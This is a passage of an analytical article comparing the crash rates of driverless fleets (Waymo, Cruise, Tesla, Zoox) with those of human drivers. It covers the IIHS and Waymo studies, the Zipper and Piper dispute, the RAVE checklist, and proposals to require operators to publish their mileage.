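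IIHS took Waymo's mileage from the 56.7-million-mile paper, so its result would be wrong if that paper overstated the distance. But an error could explain the whole 68% reduction only if Waymo had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million, and there is no sign of an error that large. IIHS also relied on the companies' accounts of their crashes, but it made its own judgements and used a different human benchmark. The agreement between the IIHS and Waymo estimates for injury crashes, 81% fewer compared with 82%, is therefore good evidence, although their methods differ too much to expect such a close match.

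### The dispute between Zipper and Piper

In January 2026, before the IIHS study came out, David Zipper (2026) argued in Bloomberg's *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the industry was celebrating too early. Kelsey Piper replied the same month in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*. She disclosed that her wife works for Google, which shares a parent company with Waymo.

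Zipper's case is strongest when he writes about robotaxis in general. He quotes Joseph Young, an IIHS spokesman, who said there was not enough data on Tesla's or Zoox's services "to draw any conclusions". Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for testing automated vehicles, told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased and transparent analysis even of Waymo. Liu also objected that Waymo mostly drove on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, and that its software kept changing. Koopman proposed that companies "reset the odometer" for safety data after a major update.

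Piper replies that a city only has to decide whether to allow Waymo, whose record is available, not whether to allow robotaxis in general. She compares Zipper's argument to doubting the safety of airliners because small private planes often crash. Timothy Lee of Understanding AI, who examines Waymo's crash reports, told her he could think of nothing obvious that Waymo was withholding from its crash statistics, but that outside analyses would be more credible.

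They disagree most sharply about deaths. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles and been in the San Francisco and Tempe crashes described earlier, each of which killed one person. Zipper cites Matthew Raifman, a Berkeley researcher, who calculated that this is about 64 million miles per death. The figure for American drivers is about 80 million, so Waymo looks worse.

Piper points out that this calculation mixes units, like the comparisons of crashes with crashed vehicles. The 64 million miles are for each Waymo car in a fatal crash, while the 80 million are for each death, however many vehicles were involved. Piper calculates that human drivers travel about 56 million miles for each vehicle in a fatal crash, which makes Waymo's record slightly better.

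Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles in the crash. One of Waymo's two crashes involved three vehicles and the other seven, so Waymo's share is about 0.47 deaths, or one death per 270 million miles. Depending on how deaths are counted, the same two crashes can make Waymo look somewhat worse than human drivers or more than three times as safe. Raifman, Koopman and Piper agree that the record was too short to show whether Waymo is safer.

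Injury crashes are common enough to compare Waymo with human drivers, so this uncertainty about deaths does not support Zipper's conclusion, in Waymo's case, that nobody knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than a human-driven one. Piper is right about this, and the IIHS study has since supplied much of the outside analysis that Liu found missing. Piper goes further than the data when she treats the lower injury rates as enough to bet on fewer deaths. The bet is reasonable, but the RAVE checklist's warning about inferring deaths from less severe crashes applies to it.

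Liu's point about slower roads still partly applies to the IIHS study. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in that study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and IIHS could not adjust for this. Waymo's study partly corrects for the difference by weighting by location, but neither study can support a claim about fast rural roads.

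Zipper also makes an argument that does not depend on doubting Waymo's record. Safer cars could still increase the total number of crashes if they led people to travel more by car. If the cars are 20% safer and total driving grows by 30%, crashes rise to 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 times their previous number, an increase of 4%. The argument holds when the safety advantage is small. With Waymo's reduction of 82%, the same growth in driving would leave 0.18 × 1.3 = 0.23 times as many injury crashes, and driving would have to grow more than fivefold to cancel the benefit. Waymo's website puts the threshold at an increase of just over 80%, which greatly understates the company's own case.

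Both calculations assume that driverless cars do all the driving and are equally safe everywhere. Some of the extra trips would replace bus and train journeys, which are very safe. Piper accepts that this concern is valid but regards it as a question about transport policy rather than about how safely Waymo's cars drive.

Zipper also argues that speed limiters, traffic cameras and safer street design would prevent crashes more cheaply. Piper replies that allowing Waymo costs taxpayers nothing and does not stop a city from doing these things too. Zipper accepts that cities can do both, but fears that politicians will use driverless cars as an excuse to put off unpopular measures, a disagreement that cannot be settled with crash records.

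### Operators that publish no mileage

The federal government does not make companies report their miles, as IIHS points out. Jang's comparison of crash types cannot make up for the missing mileage, because a fleet that had twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix of types.

Of the 576 driverless crashes in Jang's study from 2021 to 2024, 455 involved Waymo, and nearly all the others probably involved Cruise. In the more serious rear-end crashes that didn't involve Waymo, the driverless cars still struck another vehicle only about 14 times for every 100 times that one struck them. This suggests that Cruise's cars rarely ran into the vehicle ahead, but the sample is very small. The study provides almost no evidence about Tesla's or Zoox's driverless services, which started later.

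A crash count without mileage can still be useful, because dividing it by the human crash rate gives the distance at which the fleet would match human drivers. IIHS found 32 police-reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars in San Francisco. At the human rate of 2.40 per million miles, Cruise would have needed to drive about 13 million miles there to do as well as people. The filings that Chen and Shladover used show only about 730,000 miles up to August 2023, and Cruise stopped driverless service that October. The filings may not include all of Cruise's driving, but the total very probably fell far short of 13 million miles. Cruise's cars were therefore probably in more police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, though California's missing records make the size of the difference uncertain.

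Tesla's cars without a monitor had about 12 reported crashes per million miles. Waymo had an estimated 5.6 per million from June 2025 to April 2026 under the same federal reporting rule, roughly half Tesla's rate. But Tesla's driverless service began in Austin, where Waymo's estimated rate was about 10, and that estimate is probably too high. These counts include very minor crashes, so they cannot show whether Tesla's cars injure people more or less often than human drivers do.

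Zoox had 10 police-reportable crashes in IIHS's data, which end before the company began public service. Over 1 million miles, that would be a rate of 10 per million, well above the human average of 4.06, while over 10 million miles it would be 1 per million, lower than Waymo's.

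## What a fair comparison must publish and who can require it

Zoox could replace that tenfold range with a single crash rate by publishing its mileage, but no federal rule requires it to. Even with both crash counts and mileage, a researcher can make an unfair comparison by choosing the wrong drivers, streets or kind of crash, and readers can spot the mistake only if the study discloses enough detail.

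### The RAVE checklist

In January 2024, researchers from industry, insurance and universities met for two days in Washington, DC to discuss how to evaluate the safety of driverless fleets. The meeting produced the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist, according to IIHS's *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research* (2024). The checklist covers driving that has already taken place, not simulations or forecasts.

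In the checklist, Scanlon and colleagues make 15 recommendations, which they break down into 43 specific items. They label 27 of these "required" and 16 "recommended", although no authority enforces either kind. A selection shows where they drew the line:

| What a study should do | Status |
|---|---|
| Allow for differences in which crashes get reported | Required |
| Use the same units for driverless cars and human drivers | Required |
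| Allow for differences in the driving itself, such as place and time | Recommended |
| State where the cars drove and whether a person supervised them | Required |
| Name the automated system it evaluated | Recommended |
| Describe its method well enough for others to repeat it | Required |
| Draw only the conclusions that its design can support | Recommended |
| Discuss the limits of any inference from minor crashes to severe ones | Required |

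Some items that the checklist only recommends matter a great deal. In the invented city, the second fleet had 26% fewer injury crashes than the city average but 11% more than residents on the same streets. A study that reported only the 26% figure could arguably satisfy every required item, as long as it discussed the possible bias. The checklist is probably lenient here because researchers often lack the data to adjust for place and time.

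The version that Scanlon and colleagues published in 2025 lists 15 authors, seven of them from companies developing driverless vehicles. Four were at Waymo, two at Cruise and one at Torc Robotics, which develops driverless trucks. The others came from IIHS, two insurance companies, universities and a German accident-research firm.

Their employment does not affect whether the rules are correct. Matching the units is right even though it helps the companies by correcting an error that makes driverless cars look worse. Another required item works against the companies, because researchers who cannot remove a bias must choose the method that understates the cars' safety.

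Industry influence is more likely to show in what the checklist leaves out. It concentrates on crashes that injure people or could injure them, so a fleet can have an excellent record by its standards while passing stopped school buses and delaying ambulances. It also advises researchers but does not require companies to release anything. Waymo has assessed its own crash study against the checklist, which its staff helped write, but outsiders can repeat the assessment because the checklist, the study and the data are public.

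The checklist may become the basis of an international standard. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, call it "an important impetus" for a specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is developing. Work started on 28 January 2026, according to the German standards body's project page (DIN, *Road vehicles*). The document reached the working-draft stage, which is still early in ISO's process, on 18 June, according to the Albanian standards body's page (DPS, *Road vehicles*).

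The summary of ISO's draft *Road vehicles* describes the draft's contents as recommended best practices, so following them would be voluntary unless a regulator or a contract required it. The draft excludes simulations, ethics, and all outcomes other than crashes, such as near misses. Other ISO documents cover most of these topics.

### Testing "more than 10 times safer"

Waymo's claim to be "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver", which Axios quoted in July 2026, is a good headline to check. A percentage reduction converts into a multiple like this:

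human rate ÷ driverless rate = 1 ÷ (1 − reduction)

A reduction of 82% gives 1 ÷ 0.18, or about 5.6, and a reduction of 95% gives 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. Waymo's data to June 2026 and the IIHS study support a wide range of multiples:

| Crashes compared | Reduction | Human rate as a multiple of Waymo's |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo itself | 95.5% | 22 |
| Serious injury or death | 94.8% | 19 |
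| Any injury, San Francisco only | 90% | 10 |
| Any injury, all five areas | 82% | 5.6 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 5.5 |
| Police-reportable, from IIHS | 68% | About 3 |
| Any injury, Los Angeles only | 65% | 2.9 |

A company could therefore advertise any multiple from 3 to 22 without misstating any figure. The data on serious injuries support the claim of "more than 10", but not conclusively. Waymo's cars had three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Three crashes are consistent with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance, so the true multiple could be anywhere from 7 to 90. For injury crashes, of which Waymo had 183, the multiple is between about 4.8 and 6.5 after allowing for chance.

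Multiples also change quickly as a reduction approaches 100%. Waymo reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in March (a multiple of 12.5), 94% fewer in June (17) and 95% fewer in September (20), which it also expressed as "20x fewer". The figures in each release imply about three such crashes in total, so the cars probably had none in the 100 million miles added between the first and last releases. Human drivers would have had about 21 over that distance.

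That is an impressive result, although Waymo may not yet have the police reports it needs to classify the most recent crashes. But a multiple calculated from those 100 million miles alone would be infinite. Publishing a percentage avoids this problem, and publishing the two counts is better still.

A slogan is not a study, and nobody should expect it to meet 43 requirements. It can still name the machine, the humans, the crashes and the miles. For example:

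*Over 271.3 million driverless miles on ordinary streets in five American metropolitan areas up to June 2026, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same places, after an adjustment for crashes that people do not report.*

If this is too long for a headline, a shorter version is "Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than local drivers", which is only a few words longer than the original.

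Waymo's September announcement makes another claim that goes beyond the data. It says that "at least 841 people" avoided injuries, because the cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than expected and each would have injured at least one person. The "at least" allows for crashes that injure several people, but not for the uncertainty in the estimate of 841, which falls to 513 without the adjustment for unreported crashes.

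### Missing data and who holds them

Public data are at least enough to rewrite Waymo's claim. The figures needed for other fleets, and for several questions about Waymo, are missing or incomplete.

| Information | Who has it | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Mileage of other fleets | Operators, and regulators in California | Crash rates for companies other than Waymo |
| Injuries graded on the police scale | Police | Direct comparison with human crash records |
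| Miles with and without passengers | Operators, and regulators in California | Injury rates for occupied cars |
| Miles driven on each software version | Operators | A crash rate for the current software |
| Human mileage by time of day | Traffic-data companies, as estimates | A benchmark for the hours when the fleet drives |
| Human mileage by sobriety | Nobody | A crash rate for sober drivers |

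American police grade injuries on a scale called KABCO, which runs from K for a death to O for no injury. The federal reports on driverless cars use categories such as "minor", "moderate" and "serious", which do not match the KABCO grades exactly. Waymo solves this for its worst crashes by requesting the police reports. An outsider doing the same for every company would have to request the report for each crash separately.

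Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for occupied cars because Waymo does not publish separate mileage for trips with and without passengers. California's regulator does collect this information, as the earlier figure for empty miles in the state shows. Researchers could use it to check how much of Waymo's lower injury rate in California comes from cars driving without passengers.

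The last two rows of the table concern human drivers, and no driverless-car company can supply that data. Waymo explains that a crash rate for unimpaired drivers would require local estimates of both impaired crashes and miles driven while impaired. Police record some impaired crashes, but there is no record of whether drivers who got home safely were sober.

### What IIHS and Waymo propose

Teoh and colleagues sorted the federal crash reports by hand, which they consider unsustainable. They note that another analysis, which covered six more months, had nearly 50% more incidents to sort. They want researchers to be able to download the latest federal data and calculate results immediately, as they already can with the national database of fatal crashes.

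Their main proposal is that every operator report its mileage by month and location, with separate totals for driverless and supervised driving. They also suggest these changes to the crash reports:

- NHTSA would mark one report as the most complete and current for each crash, and give all reports of the same crash a shared number.
- Companies would grade injuries on the KABCO scale and describe damage with standard codes, such as "scratched bumper" or "broken glass", because "minor damage" can mean many things.
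- They would state whether the software, a person in the car or a remote driver was in control immediately before the impact, and distinguish remote driving from remote advice.
- They could no longer black out the whole account of a crash. Nearly all the accounts that the researchers read had something removed, and some were entirely blank.

These proposals would fix much of what made earlier comparisons difficult. Separating mileage by driving mode would show what Tesla counted in the ten million autonomous miles it announced. Recording who was in control would help resolve the cases where Tesla reported its software as engaged while a remote operator was driving.

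Teoh and colleagues also ask states to include coordinates consistently in police crash records, which would make local human benchmarks quicker to produce and more accurate. California's records often lack coordinates, so the researchers had to match crashes to the study area by city and region names.

Waymo told Axios that it supports the recommendations. In *Building Scientific Consensus*, its researchers go further and call on developers to release their mileage whether or not a government requires it. Waymo would benefit, because it already publishes its mileage and has a good record, while a rival with a poor record would have to reveal it. The public would also benefit from that disclosure, so Waymo's interest doesn't weaken the proposal.

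The same researchers warn that more data also gives companies more opportunity to select favourable results. Suppose that a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers and its owner compares four kinds of crash in each of five cities. Each of the 20 comparisons has a 5% chance of wrongly showing an improvement. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The owner would therefore have a 64% chance of finding a result to advertise. To prevent this, the researchers recommend that companies publish their human benchmarks and choose their outcomes and time periods before they see the results. Waymo's reductions are too large and consistent to be explained by this kind of selection, but it might explain a smaller fleet's.

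They also recommend reporting several time periods, including a recent one and, where there are enough miles, one for each software version. An all-time average uses the most data but changes slowly when a fleet gets better or worse. Waymo's headline figures are all-time averages. Its downloads do not break down mileage by software version, so outsiders cannot calculate the most informative rate for the cars now on the road.

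### What the law requires

The US Standing General Order does not cover how many miles a company's cars drive or, as IIHS noted in July 2026, whether a human was supervising during those miles. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) describes Waymo as the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily releases its driverless mileage.

NHTSA issues the order and changed its reporting thresholds in 2025, so it could presumably add a mileage requirement the same way. Congress could also create a permanent requirement. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a trade group, has recommended a national data repository as part of a proposed federal law, but Axios reported in July that legislation was stalled. A repository would help outside researchers only if companies had to contribute their mileage and the public could see it.

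California requires more than the federal government does. Since 2014, companies testing automated cars there have had to report any crash that causes damage or injury, however slight. State regulators also collect mileage, which let the Berkeley researchers compare Waymo with Cruise. California remains one of Waymo's largest markets, so a government can require mileage without driving the industry away. But California's data cannot be used to calculate a crash rate for Tesla's driverless cars in Texas.

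Other governments rely more on approving vehicles before they go into service and then monitoring them:

| Jurisdiction | What companies must report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Safety information, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 and regulations made under it | The government, which must publish yearly conclusions about the vehicles' performance |
| European Union | Safety-relevant events in service, under a 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles | The authorities that approve vehicles |
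| Countries applying UN Regulation 157 | Critical incidents involving automated lane-keeping systems | The authorities that approve vehicles |
| China | Crashes and operating data, under national pilot rules from 2023 and city regulations | National and local authorities |

Britain comes closest to requiring a public answer on safety. Its government must monitor whether authorised vehicles meet the statement of safety principles, which includes the standard of careful and competent driving. In preparation, before the Act, *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Chapman, 2022) specified a minimum dataset for the Department for Transport. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so the yearly reports are still some way off.

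The UN regulation comes from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, whose rules many countries adopt but the United States does not. Like the EU and Chinese rules, its main use is to inform regulators. A regulator with complete data can compare companies and act against a dangerous one without publishing anything. The public must then trust the regulator's judgement, whereas anyone can check Waymo's calculations.

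### Trade secrets, cost and unequal data on humans

Companies have some reason to keep detailed crash data to themselves. A recording of a near miss, with everything the sensors detected, could help a competitor improve its software, and the exact route of a taxi trip could identify the passenger. *Building Scientific Consensus* accepts that these are real concerns. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) studies what discourages companies from sharing safety-critical data and how to encourage sharing.

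A monthly mileage total reveals much less. It could show competitors how fast a service is growing, but companies often announce that themselves. Tesla has already publicised ten million miles, so its total mileage is hardly a secret, and splitting that total into driverless and supervised miles would disclose nothing about how its software works. Waymo releases its mileage by small area within each city rather than by trip, which protects passengers' privacy and still lets researchers adjust for location.

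PARTS, a partnership between the American government and companies with nearly 70% of the car market, is an existing model for sharing more sensitive data. It studies how well driver-assistance features prevent crashes. MITRE, a non-profit organisation, holds the data and keeps competitors from identifying one another. Pooling data works well for finding out whether automatic braking is effective in general. It would be a poor substitute for publishing each driverless company's crash rate, because pooled results for Waymo and Cruise would have hidden that one crashed about four times as often as the other.

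Cost is a weaker objection. Driverless cars routinely record where they go, so adding up their miles by month and city should cost little. Classifying injuries and damage would take more work, but companies already write an account of each crash, and standard codes might save them time. The present system also burdens researchers, who have to clean up the reports, and cities, which have to decide about a service without knowing its crash rate.

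A published mileage total is useful only if it is accurate, so it would have to be verified, at some expense. *Building Scientific Consensus* suggests that independent auditors could check companies' analyses, and they could check the mileage at the same time. A legal requirement would also give companies a stronger reason to be truthful. Cruise, for example, had to pay for submitting a false crash report.

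The strongest objection to requiring full publication is that the data on human drivers is less complete. Companies could fairly complain about having to publish every minor collision and every mile when two-thirds of human drivers' minor collisions may go unrecorded. Critics could then compare the complete record with the incomplete one, as some have done. This is a reason to publish enough detail to match the two records, but it does not justify withholding mileage. Governments already estimate human mileage by area and type of road, so asking driverless companies for the same information holds them to no higher standard.

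*Building Scientific Consensus* points out that human data will increasingly limit these comparisons, because driverless cars record far more about their driving than anyone knows about how people drive. Companies should therefore start by publishing the details that have a human equivalent, such as location, road type, injury severity and type of crash. Mileage by software version has no human equivalent but is still worth requiring, because a city needs to know whether the latest release is as safe as the one before.

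Better human data would have to come mostly from governments. They could record the coordinates of every reported crash, measure traffic by the hour and repeat roadside surveys of drunk driving more often. These measures would improve the human benchmark for every driverless fleet and help cities find out where and when their residents are most likely to crash.
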